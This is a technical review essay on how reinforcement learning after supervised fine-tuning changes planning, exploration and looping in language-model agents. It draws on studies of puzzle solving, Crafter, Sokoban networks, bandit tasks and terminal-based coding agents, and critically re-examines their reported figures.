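The third format, which *Train an Imaginative Agent* describes as new, was absent from the demonstrations, but the SFT model used it for 20 of the 400 puzzles before RL. At that rate, about a third of GRPO groups of eight would contain an example. RL made this rare behaviour common. The format combined two others that the model had already learned, much as the macros in the rewrite grammar combined known steps. In one published example, the model made a third plan after two failures, whereas the demonstrations stopped at two.

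After RL, whenever the model wrote a second plan, it had predicted that the first would fail. Before RL, it had predicted this in 32 per cent of comparisons on three-box Deadlock, the figure quoted in the paper's main text, but in 54 to 58 per cent on the other three sets. The researchers also executed the rejected first plans, and on each set at least 95 per cent of them failed.

The model still fails to reject many plans that don't work. After 200 steps, it wrote a single plan for 277 of the 400 puzzles but solved only 164 puzzles in total. Even if every success came from a single plan, 113 single plans failed. The model's rejections are reliable, but it rejects at most about half of its failing first plans.

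RL also stopped the model from writing and comparing two plans before it knew whether the first would work, a habit it had learned from SFT. The reward did not favour shorter traces, so GRPO probably suppressed these comparisons because they were more common in failed attempts. The model may sometimes have chosen the worse plan, but the study did not test this.

The evidence from branching is less convincing. The average number of branches per trace rose from 1.70 to 1.95 after 150 steps, then fell to 1.89 after 200, while success kept rising. The share of traces with any branch rose only from 81.8 to 83.5 per cent. These changes are probably too small to explain a 20-point gain in success.

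The branches also became more concentrated on critical states. The SFT demonstrations had placed every branch at a critical state, so RL may have made the model follow that rule more reliably on larger puzzles rather than taught it where to think. Blocking the model from branching after RL and measuring how many more puzzles it fails would show whether the branches help.

### Explicit plans in Crafter

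Agima decides whether to imagine another plan before it acts. In a longer game, an agent also has to decide when to stop following its current plan and make a new one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Learning When to Plan*, using Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. The player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and can unlock 22 achievements. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and replies with one action, optionally writing a plan first.

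They first measured how often planning helps a model without any training on the game. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got these results:

| How often it plans | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

More planning can therefore make an agent worse. In a separate task that involved finding a path through a partly hidden graph, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan. The best planning frequency also depends on the model. The smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned.

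Paglieri and colleagues then trained this smaller model. To generate the SFT data, the 70-billion-parameter model played 1,024 games, planning at a fixed interval of between 2 and 12 steps in each game. They trained one version on the plans and actions, and another on the same actions without the plans. They used PPO for RL.

| Llama 3.1 8B, score in Crafter | Actions only | Plans and actions |
|---|---|---|
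| RL without SFT | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| SFT | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The demonstrations already contained planning, so RL did not introduce it. After SFT, the planning agent scored 0.057 higher than the agent without plans, and RL widened the lead to 0.089. About two thirds of the final lead came from the demonstrations. RL raised the planning agent's score by 0.044 and the other agent's by 0.012. If the score is the share of the 22 achievements, 0.044 is about one more achievement per game.

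The agent trained with RL alone still planned too much. It produced about 10,800 tokens, more than six times as many as the agent trained with both SFT and RL, and had the lowest score in the table. The model had to learn from SFT how to act for several steps without a new plan before RL could make planning useful.

### What RL added to the demonstrated plans

During training, the agent gradually planned less often and wrote shorter plans. Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge its plans before and after RL and found small improvements. The agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16 per cent. It had a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, for 41 per cent of its new plans, up from 35 per cent.

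The second measure is also easy to misread because it covers more than reactions to surprises. The judge was told to count a new plan as justified if the agent had completed the old one. An agent that plans less often also leaves more time for something to happen between plans, which could raise the share of justified plans even if the agent got no better at deciding when to plan.

How much the agent plans depends heavily on the details of training. In early runs, penalties for overly frequent planning and other faults often made agents stop planning. In another test, with a weak penalty for drifting from the SFT model, the agent planned only once, at the start of the game. The weak penalty alone may not explain this, because the test also left out the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training, and the settings listed for the main experiments include the same penalty.

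When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent for each token of a plan, it planned less but scored about the same. They suggest that a well-trained agent internalises its planning and no longer has to write it down. The written plans may equally have stopped contributing much. Deleting or replacing a trained agent's plans and measuring the effect on its score would help distinguish these explanations.

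Their experiment with human plans comes close to this. A person wrote plans for the agent to carry out. One sequence was to look for iron, find a suitable place, put down a crafting table and furnace, make an iron pickaxe and collect a diamond. After about 20 attempts, the agent trained with both methods collected a diamond, which no agent had managed on its own. Paglieri and colleagues report that it followed the plans more consistently than the agent trained with SFT alone and made fewer mistakes in combat.

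This suggests that the plan can guide the agent's actions. But the demonstration shows the best of about 20 attempts, with no measured success rate for each agent, and the person supplied the foresight. RL seems to have made the agent better at carrying out a plan, but not necessarily at choosing one. In one run on its own, the agent correctly planned to make an iron pickaxe and collected the iron, but tried to craft the tool without access to a furnace.

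### Sokoban networks without demonstrations

Agima and the Crafter agent both learned to write plans from demonstrations. To see whether RL can produce planning without demonstrations, researchers have studied much smaller networks that learn Sokoban from scratch. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained one such network on 250 million moves. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers did not give it a model of how the board changes or a search procedure. It keeps internal values for each square and updates them three times per move.

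Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and these plans influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of its route in advance.

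A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the plans. If g is the network's internal state at square (x, y), and w is the direction in that state that the probe associates with, say, "push the box left", they replaced the state with

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_{\text{left}}$$

They did this on 400 specially designed levels, 200 for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. Each level had a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover the network's three layers:

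| Plan they changed | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The network held a representation of a route, and editing that representation made the agent take a different route. This is much more direct evidence of planning than a written plan or a higher score.

But hand-made levels with two clear routes are an easy case. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a more precise edit on about 24,000 cases from standard hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box worked 49 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent if a case counted as a success when any of the three other directions worked. Changing the agent's own route worked only 7 per cent of the time, so on hard levels the plan seems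 to consist mainly of box movements. Many edits failed because the network would not push a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers stopped editing, it usually returned to a better plan.

The evidence that the network evaluates competing plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples of the decoded plan first taking a blocked route, then changing to a longer one that works. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change but found no sign that the network holds several plans at once and compares their value, though they have low confidence in this negative result. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced part of the mechanism. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and suppresses them at obstacles. This process could find a good route by repairing a single plan, without listing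 alternatives.

These networks show that RL can create plans that guide action several dozen moves ahead, but not that it did so in Agima. The Sokoban networks learned from at least 250 million moves, while Agima had 200 training steps. The reward in the 2024 study also gave credit for each box on a target, while Agima was rewarded only for solving the whole puzzle. Agima also began RL with a way of looking ahead learned from demonstrations, so there was less need for RL to create another.

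### Walking in circles to gain time

The 2024 study also found that the network sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started before touching any box. This looks degenerate because each move carries a 0.1-point penalty. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves of a level.

The circles are useful because the network keeps updating its plan while it walks. Its plans were worse than usual at the start of a circle and improved about 60 per cent faster per step than at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the network wait for six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent's next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these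 replaced many of their circles with waiting.

This behaviour would have looked like a fault in a count of repeated moves, and a penalty strong enough to remove it might have made the agent worse at Sokoban. But once a level has become unsolvable, the same network also walks in circles until time runs out, even though extra computation can no longer help.

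## Bandit tasks: greedy and repeated choices

Repetition is easier to judge in a multi-armed bandit than in Sokoban. In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. Each arm's rewards vary randomly around its own average, which the agent doesn't know. The task tests one part of planning, giving up some reward now for information useful later. It can't test whether an agent can plan a route, because choices don't change the arms.

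### Regret and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Regret is the reward an agent can expect to lose by not choosing the best arm every time. Over T steps it is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ with the subscript a_t is the average of the arm chosen at step t.

A greedy agent always takes the arm with the best observed average. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus for arms it knows little about, and takes the arm with the highest total:

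$$\text{UCB}_t(a)=\hat\mu_t(a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}}$$

Here N is the number of times the agent has chosen arm a, and α sets the size of the bonus. An untried arm has an infinite score, so UCB begins by trying every arm once. With α = 1, three arms might look like this after ten choices:

| Arm | True average | Times chosen | Observed average | Bonus | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
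| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

The greedy agent chooses A and may never return to B, the best arm. UCB chooses C. If C gives a reward of 0.2 again, C's score falls to 1.30 and UCB chooses B next. The regret so far is 1.8, and choosing A 40 more times would add 8.

A greedy choice is degenerate only if enough choices remain for the agent to benefit from exploring. With one choice left, the agent cannot use what it learns, so it should take the arm that looks best.

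### Greediness and action coverage

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The bandit's arms were coloured buttons, and each game lasted 50 steps. At each step, the prompt listed every past choice and its reward, and the model reasoned briefly in writing before naming a button.

Greediness was measured by action coverage, the share of arms that the agent has tried at least once. With ten arms, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 per cent of them and the two larger models 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, every model tried only about 25 per cent. Coverage stopped rising after about ten steps, and extending the game to 100 steps did not increase it. With 20 arms, the larger models tried at most 45 per cent. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models showed similar patterns.

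An agent can try most of the arms and still explore poorly. One that chooses at random would try over 99 per cent of ten arms in 50 steps, but would still have high regret. With 20 arms, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB despite their low coverage, because UCB spends 20 of its 50 steps trying every arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of steps. Coverage also depends on how the arms are labelled. The largest model tried almost 90 per cent of ten arms when they had numbers instead of colours.

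### Frequency bias and copycat behaviour

Frequency bias means repeating the most common choice in the history even though another arm has given higher rewards. To test for it, Schmied and colleagues generated short histories of random choices and then repeated the last choice up to 100 times. The smallest model picked the most frequent arm in 96 per cent of cases. The largest did so in 14 per cent and mostly chose greedily instead.

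This resembles a problem in imitation learning called copycat bias. For example, a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a model that sees past actions can reach a low SFT loss by repeating the last action, without using information about the road.

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Schmied and colleagues concluded that frequency bias is an artefact of supervised pretraining. In the 2026 version, they say only that it may be, and add limited model capability as another possible cause. The weaker claim fits the results better, because the largest model also went through supervised pretraining but mostly lacks the bias. They did not vary the pretraining data, which would test the cause directly.

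### The knowing-doing gap

The third failure is a gap between what a model works out and what it does. Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write down the UCB rule, calculate the score of each button and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one. The table shows the share of all steps:

| | Chose the best button under UCB | Chose the best button already tried | Other choice |
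|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Reasoning wrong | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The paper gives headline figures of 87 per cent for correct reasoning and 64 per cent for greedy choices after correct reasoning. But the top row adds up to 90.3 per cent, and the 64 per cent is 58.1 divided by that total.

The knowing-doing gap overlaps with greediness more than it seems to. A choice counts as greedy here only if it has the highest UCB score among the tried buttons but not among all buttons, so every greedy choice happened while the best button under UCB was still untried. A model that ignores one button for 40 steps adds 40 failures to the count. The "knowing" part is also easy in these cases, since recognizing that an untried button has an infinite score takes no arithmetic.

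In the published example, the model has tried only the blue and green buttons. It gives the other buttons infinite scores and notes that it will explore them later, but then writes that green has the highest score. It chooses green based on that conclusion, so the mistake is in its reasoning from the scores to the conclusion. Schmied and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model to prefer untried buttons with infinite scores, and the results were similar.

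### What RL changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with RL for 30,000 updates. They used PPO's clipped objective because GRPO would have needed several attempts from the same point in each game. They credited each choice with the rewards that followed it, so an early try that uncovered a good arm could also get credit for the rewards from later choices of that arm.

With ten arms, the smallest model's coverage first fell and then rose, ending 12 percentage points higher, at roughly half of the arms. With 20 arms it rose by 13 points. Its regret moved closer to UCB's but did not reach it. Its frequency bias also weakened, with the share of frequent choices falling from 96 to 67 per cent. For histories with at most ten repetitions, the choices changed as follows:

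| Gemma 2 2B | Most frequent button | Best button so far | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| After RL | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The middle column is the remainder after subtracting the two published figures. Most of the change was toward buttons that were neither the most frequent nor the best so far. Some of these choices may be useful exploration and others noise. The bias stayed strong after many repetitions, perhaps because the training games lasted only 50 steps and included nothing like a history with 90 repetitions.

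The evidence for the 9-billion-parameter model is mixed. Schmied and colleagues report in the main text that RL lowered its regret, but they note in the appendix that the untrained version did better in the main comparison. They suggest that RL taught the model to explore more, which lowers reward in a short game but may raise it in a longer one. That would be a strange result, because the training rewards covered exactly the 50 steps of the short game.

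Their abstract also says that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they report measuring the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model and only before RL. *PaperGuide* (2026) later used a similar test with three arms on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a trained agent of the same size. When its reasoning was correct, the trained agent chose correctly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for Qwen. But the reasoning was correct in only 14 to 17 per cent of steps, below the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The models may have had trouble with the answer format, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

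RL had a larger effect on two other tasks. In a film-recommendation bandit, the smallest model went from no better than random to about as good as a version of UCB designed for that task. The prompt included numbers describing the user's preference for each film, so the model may have learned to use those numbers instead of exploring.

The other task was Tic-tac-toe, where a good move depends on the opponent's replies. The model's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale where −1 is losing every game and 1 is winning every game. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, the trained model scored only 0.45 against the random opponent.

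This could be planning, but Tic-tac-toe is small enough to memorise. It has 5,478 reachable positions, and training covered roughly 770,000 moves if each of the 12,000 updates used 128 moves and each move was used twice. Testing the model on positions held out of training would help separate planning from recall.

### Supervised training on expert play

The Gemma models had been instruction-tuned, but not on demonstrations of bandit play. These results therefore show what RL adds to a general assistant, but leave open whether it removes degenerate strategies that remain after SFT on the task itself.

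Schmied and colleagues trained a separate version of the smallest model on UCB's play, using 32,000 games with a total of 1.6 million choices. Of the two datasets, one included the calculations behind each choice and the other included only the choices. Both brought regret close to UCB's. RL did not, although it used more choices, about 3.8 million over 30,000 updates of 128 each. Without written reasoning, RL barely reached the level of the untrained model with reasoning, while SFT still matched UCB.

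RL is therefore not needed to remove greediness when good demonstrations exist, though it has the advantage of not requiring an expert. Bandits are a favourable case for SFT because a short program can generate as much expert play as a developer wants.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, compared the two methods more closely, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and five arms. The prompt gave the number of tries and the average reward for each arm. One RL version used the bandit's own rewards. Another got a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same arm as UCB, which is a way of imitating an expert through RL. The table shows results for the larger model over 64 games of 300 steps:

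| | Chose the best arm | Chose greedily | Games in which it never chose the best arm from step 150 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 |
| Purely greedy rule | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 |
| SFT on UCB's play | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 |
| RL, bandit rewards | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| RL, reward for matching UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 |

Unlike Gemma, which explored too little, this starting model explored too much, and RL made it greedier. RL reduced greediness in one study and increased it in the other, probably because it moved each model towards behaviour that earned more reward in 50-step training games. The finding that RL mitigates greediness therefore reflects Gemma's starting behaviour more than RL itself.

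Chen and colleagues warn that both kinds of training make agents more likely to permanently abandon the best arm, but the counts are small. A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 6 to 0 about 3 per cent of the time, but it would produce a 3 to 0 split 25 per cent of the time. UCB itself abandoned the best arm in three games.

The model rewarded for matching UCB is better evidence that RL can create a bad habit. Early in training, it wrote the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes. Later, 98 per cent of its written reasoning used a changed formula in which the bonus depends on ln(N + 1) instead of ln t. With the paper's setting of α = 0.5, the bonus for an arm tried once stays at 0.42, whereas under UCB it reaches 1.19 by step 300 and keeps growing. A single unlucky reward can therefore rule out a good arm permanently.

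A model trained with SFT on UCB's play in games with rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic errors when rewards could be negative, while the RL version rewarded for matching UCB performed well. But the 3-billion-parameter model learned nothing useful from RL with a regret-based reward, and improved only with UCB as a teacher, through either SFT or RL. Neither study applied RL to a model that had first learned from UCB's play, so neither directly tests what RL adds after SFT on the task.

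### Penalties for invalid answers and bonuses for exploring

During RL, Schmied and colleagues subtracted 5 from the reward whenever the model failed to name a valid button, which soon eliminated invalid answers. Eliminating them can't explain much of the fall in regret, because the starting models gave invalid answers in at most 3.2 per cent of steps. It might explain a little of the early fall in coverage, because the program replaced every invalid answer with a random choice, and these random choices disappeared as the model learned the format.

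In a separate run, an exploration bonus gave the model an extra reward of 1 for each button it tried for the first time in a game. Coverage rose to 70 per cent, from 50 per cent with ordinary RL. This is weak evidence that the model understood the value of information, because the bonus directly rewards coverage. The fall in regret is better evidence, since the bonus does not count towards regret. It shows that the additional tries were useful, though the model still left 30 per cent of buttons untried.

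A bonus can also encourage superficial variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar bonus for final answers that a model has rarely given to a question. The method excludes the answer's own tokens from the update to keep the model from getting the bonus by changing only the answer.

A simpler fix, which needed no training, was to have a program make the models try every button once before choosing freely. Regret fell sharply, and the largest model came close to UCB. The models could use the information well once they had it, but they did not reliably collect it on their own. In a bandit, a few lines of code can make them do so.

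### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these tests, or the RL training, on models released in 2026. Related studies from that year suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a task. In most runs they settled on one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, while UCB mostly found the better one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that LLMs explored too little in two-armed bandits, and that raising the temperature made their choices look more varied without changing the underlying strategy.

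More capable models may explore better outside bandit tasks. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let models explore three text environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a task. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, found 89.5 per cent of the important places, objects and states on average, against 49.3 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. Much of the difference may come from GPT-4.1 stopping earlier, after about 36 steps on average compared with about 86 for Claude. The comparison does not show whether RL is responsible, because the models differ in much more than their RL training.

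## Coding and tool-using agents: loops reduced and loops created

A coding agent types commands into a terminal, reads the output and decides what to type next, often for a hundred steps or more. Unlike a model in a bandit task, it has no fixed list of options that a few lines of code could make it try one by one. It can get stuck running the same failing command, or stop before the work is finished. Several studies from 2026 compare how often such failures occur before and after RL.

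### Shorter runs and longer runs

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, applied RL to Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model. They used 1,700 expert-written tasks and no SFT stage of their own. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the work broke existing features. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that involve adding features to existing software, the agent solved 49 tasks after RL, up from 30 in their own run of the original model. The median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of long command-line tasks.

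To find out what had changed, they read pairs of runs, mostly on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved. They describe four kinds of failure:

| Failure before RL | Example | Behaviour after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Lost requirements | Put two functions in the wrong place, against requirement 18 of 20 | Carries every requirement through to the final review |
| Narrow testing | Tested only the one form of function that its code could handle | Starts from the specification's own example, then tries other forms |
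| Silent regressions | Stopped web pages from shifting as they load, partly by deleting two components that had to stay | Notes what must stay the same before editing |
| Weak ground truth | Treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, and built its test data on the same assumption | Constructs a test case with a known answer |

Each time, the original model finished without confirming that the whole job was done, so these cases are closer to stopping early, and none is a loop. Its failed DeepSWE runs fit this description, since the median one passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested feature. The trained agent therefore seems to check more of its work in fewer steps.

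However, the table has no counts, and the choice of tasks almost guarantees its pattern. Two runs of the same model would also differ on some tasks, and pairs chosen this way would always show the second run avoiding the first run's mistake. Reading the tasks that only the original model solved would be a fair check. The researchers work for Surge AI, whose training tasks they were testing.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, found that RL made runs longer. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on another model's solutions to software bugs. They then ran RL on short Python problems, with a reward for passing all the tests. Their algorithm, RLOO, compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does. They measured the agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source software, with three runs per task:

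| Average per run | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Share of tool responses that were errors | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Self-corrections in the text | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Reward | 0.19 | 0.33 |

These measurements, from the paper's appendix, contradict its main text, which describes the trained agent's behaviour as compact. The agent made about 50 per cent more errors after RL. If the error rate had stayed at 31.6 per cent, the extra calls alone would have raised the error count to 7.8, so about two thirds of the additional errors came from making more calls and the rest from a slightly higher error rate. Despite these errors, the agent solved 18 tasks that it had failed before RL and failed only one that it had previously solved.

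Much of the improvement came from more runs ending with a score. The share that did so must have risen from about 29 to 61 per cent, because the overall average reward rose from 0.19 to 0.33 while the average among scored runs fell from 0.65 to 0.54. Raoof and colleagues say the average among scored runs fell because the newly scored runs, which used to time out, were harder.

A second RL run from the same starting model, on tasks modelled on freelance work, had the opposite effect. The agent made 8 per cent fewer tool calls and 59 per cent fewer self-corrections. On one finance question, the number of turns fell from 113 to 12. A language model that compared the runs described the agent before RL as stuck in loops of malformed tool calls, which it stopped making after training.

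Raoof and colleagues conclude that the two agents learned opposite habits because their RL tasks differed. Some of the contrast may instead come from the test tasks. The starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per run in the first comparison and 19.7 times in the second, so the two comparisons must have used very different test tasks.

### Measures of looping, recovery and early stopping

Neither the length of a run nor its number of errors can identify a degenerate strategy. Suppose the order database in the refund task rejects the number 4417. Three agents might respond as follows:

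| Agent | Commands | Errors | Repeated commands | Errors followed by the same command | Correct refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the same query six times, then gives up | 6 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | No |
| Retries once, tries 004417, finds the order by customer name, then completes the task | 6 | 3 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Names a figure at once | 0 | 0 | – | – | No |

The first two runs are equally long, although the agent is stuck only in the first. The third is the shortest and has no errors, but only because the agent never tried to look anything up.

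The repeated-command rate is the share of commands that the agent has already used in the same run. With C commands in total, of which U are distinct, it is

$$r = 1-\frac{U}{C}$$

This measure needs care, because repetition is often useful. A programmer who makes 40 different edits and runs the same test after each one uses 80 commands, of which 41 are distinct, so the repetition rate is 49 per cent. Counting only identical retries after an error excludes most of these cases, but it still includes sensible second attempts after a network failure.

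Recovery after an error is the share of errors that the agent gets past within a fixed number of further steps. It differs from the retry rate because an agent can keep changing its command without ever fixing the problem. Stronger agents reach harder parts of a task and meet different errors, so the fairest comparison would be to save the state of the computer when an error occurs and let each agent continue from there.

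An agent stops prematurely when it ends the run itself with the task unfinished and enough time left for a step that would help. A tester could check for this by restarting the agent from that point and seeing whether it can finish the task.

Two earlier studies counted some of these behaviours. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to operate an Android phone and sorted its failures into not recovering from a mistake, getting stuck midway and reaching the wrong goal. Of these, RL reduced failures to recover the most compared with SFT on human demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025) used an RL method called LOOP to train an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They report that after training, the agent gave up less often when a call to an app failed.

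### Identical retries before and after GRPO

The most direct counts of looping come from Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal sessions generated by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and then ran GRPO on 2,392 terminal tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks and 16 attempts at each:

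| | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps, all runs | 13 | 51 | 41 |
| Median steps, successful runs | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Exact command repeats per run | 19.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 |
| Errors per run | 10.2 | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Errors followed by the same command | 40.5% | 55.5% | 0.7% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 2.7% | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 10 | 22 | 21 |

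Here the degenerate strategy is present after SFT and almost gone after RL. Run length would have been a poor indicator of this change, since the median fell only from 51 steps to 41 and successful runs became longer.

SFT more than doubled the number of repeats, but it also made the runs about four times as long, so the retry rate is the better comparison. That rate rose by 15 percentage points. The copycat bias seen in the bandit tasks, where the agent repeats its last action, could be one cause. Longer training is not the cause, since a second pass over the same demonstrations left the retry rate at 53 per cent.

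One control run suggests that the agent must learn to connect commands with their results. In this run, Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict terminal output as well as commands, but took the output from unrelated sessions. The resulting agent repeated its command after 76 per cent of errors, possibly because it had learned to pay less attention to terminal output.

The retries probably disappeared because GRPO suppresses behaviour that is more common in failed rollouts, and an agent that repeats a failing command uses up its limited time. Rejection fine-tuning would also favour runs without loops, so comparing the two methods would show whether GRPO needed the failed rollouts to remove the retries.

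After GRPO, the agent ran into about as many separate problems as before, but it almost never repeated a command that had just failed. Before RL, about 13 of the 23.7 errors per run were followed by the same command, and 10.5 were not. After RL, 12.3 of the 12.4 errors were not. The 10.5 and 12.3 roughly measure how many different failures the agent met, because when it repeats a failing command, only the last failure in the series is counted.

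That change raised the number of successful attempts modestly, from 131 to 175 out of 1,424. The other 1,249 attempts still failed, with hardly any exact repetition. In most failed runs, then, the agent probably looped because it did not know what to do next, and stopping the loops did not supply that knowledge.

The exact-repeat count also misses commands repeated with slightly different wording. Before RL, at least two thirds of the repeats did not follow an error, and some were probably useful, such as rerunning a test. At one exact repeat per run, the trained agent can hardly be rerunning identical tests, so it may be rewording its commands slightly each time. A review of its runs did find frequent terminal resets and repeated rewrites.

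### Learning to predict the terminal's output

Zhang and colleagues mainly propose a change to the SFT stage. Ordinary SFT trains an agent only on the commands in a demonstration, with the terminal's replies as context. Their method, ActObs, also trains the model to predict the replies, though it will never have to write them. The idea is that a model has to represent what a command does in order to predict its output.

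This did not prevent loops. After SFT, the ActObs agent repeated 48.1 commands per run, slightly more than the ordinary one, and GRPO reduced the number to 1.2. The agents differed in how often they turned to something new, such as another tool or a script, when they stalled. The researchers counted 42 such cases in two groups of runs with more varied outputs, one of which was ActObs, and 16 in two groups with less varied outputs.

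One task required starting a virtual machine. The successful ActObs agent raised the machine's memory from 128 megabytes to 512 and then to 1,024, which was enough. The ordinary agents left the memory at its default and failed. A loop detector that ignored small differences between commands would have flagged the successful run because its commands were nearly identical.

The overall benefit of ActObs is uncertain. After GRPO, the ActObs agent solved 24 tasks at least once, against 21 for the ordinary SFT agent, but a smaller share of its individual attempts succeeded (11.0 per cent against 12.3). Five tasks were solved only by the ActObs agent and two only by the ordinary SFT agent. If either agent were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these seven tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 per cent of the time.

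Another variant trained the agent to predict terminal output during RL instead. Starting from ordinary SFT, the agent made 6.8 errors per run, about half as many as with plain GRPO, but its success rate was lower, at 9.6 per cent compared with 12.3 per cent.

### Loops that remain after RL

The training tasks in that study came from *Endless Terminals*, by Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026). They had language models write 3,255 terminal tasks and their tests, and kept only tasks that OpenAI's o3 model could solve at least once in 16 attempts. Their best agent was a version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned from 15,000 demonstrations. PPO with a pass-or-fail reward raised its score from 42.6 to 59.0 per cent on new tasks of the same kind, and from 1.1 to 6.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

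The trained agent failed all five attempts at 77 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It got stuck in loops on 30 of the 77, or 39 per cent, and ran out of turns on 20, with 11 tasks in both groups. On the remaining 38, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in fields such as cryptanalysis where it lacked knowledge. We have no comparable count from before RL, so loops could have become rarer or more common during training.

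Gandhi and colleagues also measured command diversity, the number of distinct commands divided by the total number of commands after the first error. It averaged 0.49 in successful runs and 0.18 in failures with loops. At 0.18, the agent uses each distinct command between five and six times on average.

They say this suggests that trying alternatives after an error is crucial for success. The comparison is partly circular, because runs selected for repeating commands are bound to have low diversity. Failures without loops would be a more informative comparison. If their diversity is also around 0.49, then diversity identifies loops but does not predict success. The programmer in the earlier example also scores close to 0.49 by running the same test after every edit.

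Loops were common here but almost absent in the GRPO agent of Zhang and colleagues, which is surprising because that agent learned from many of the same tasks and also started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The two studies differ in their demonstrations, RL algorithms and agent software, so no single explanation stands out. One possible explanation is that Gandhi and colleagues trained with at most 16 turns but tested with 64, so the agent had never practised going past turn 16.

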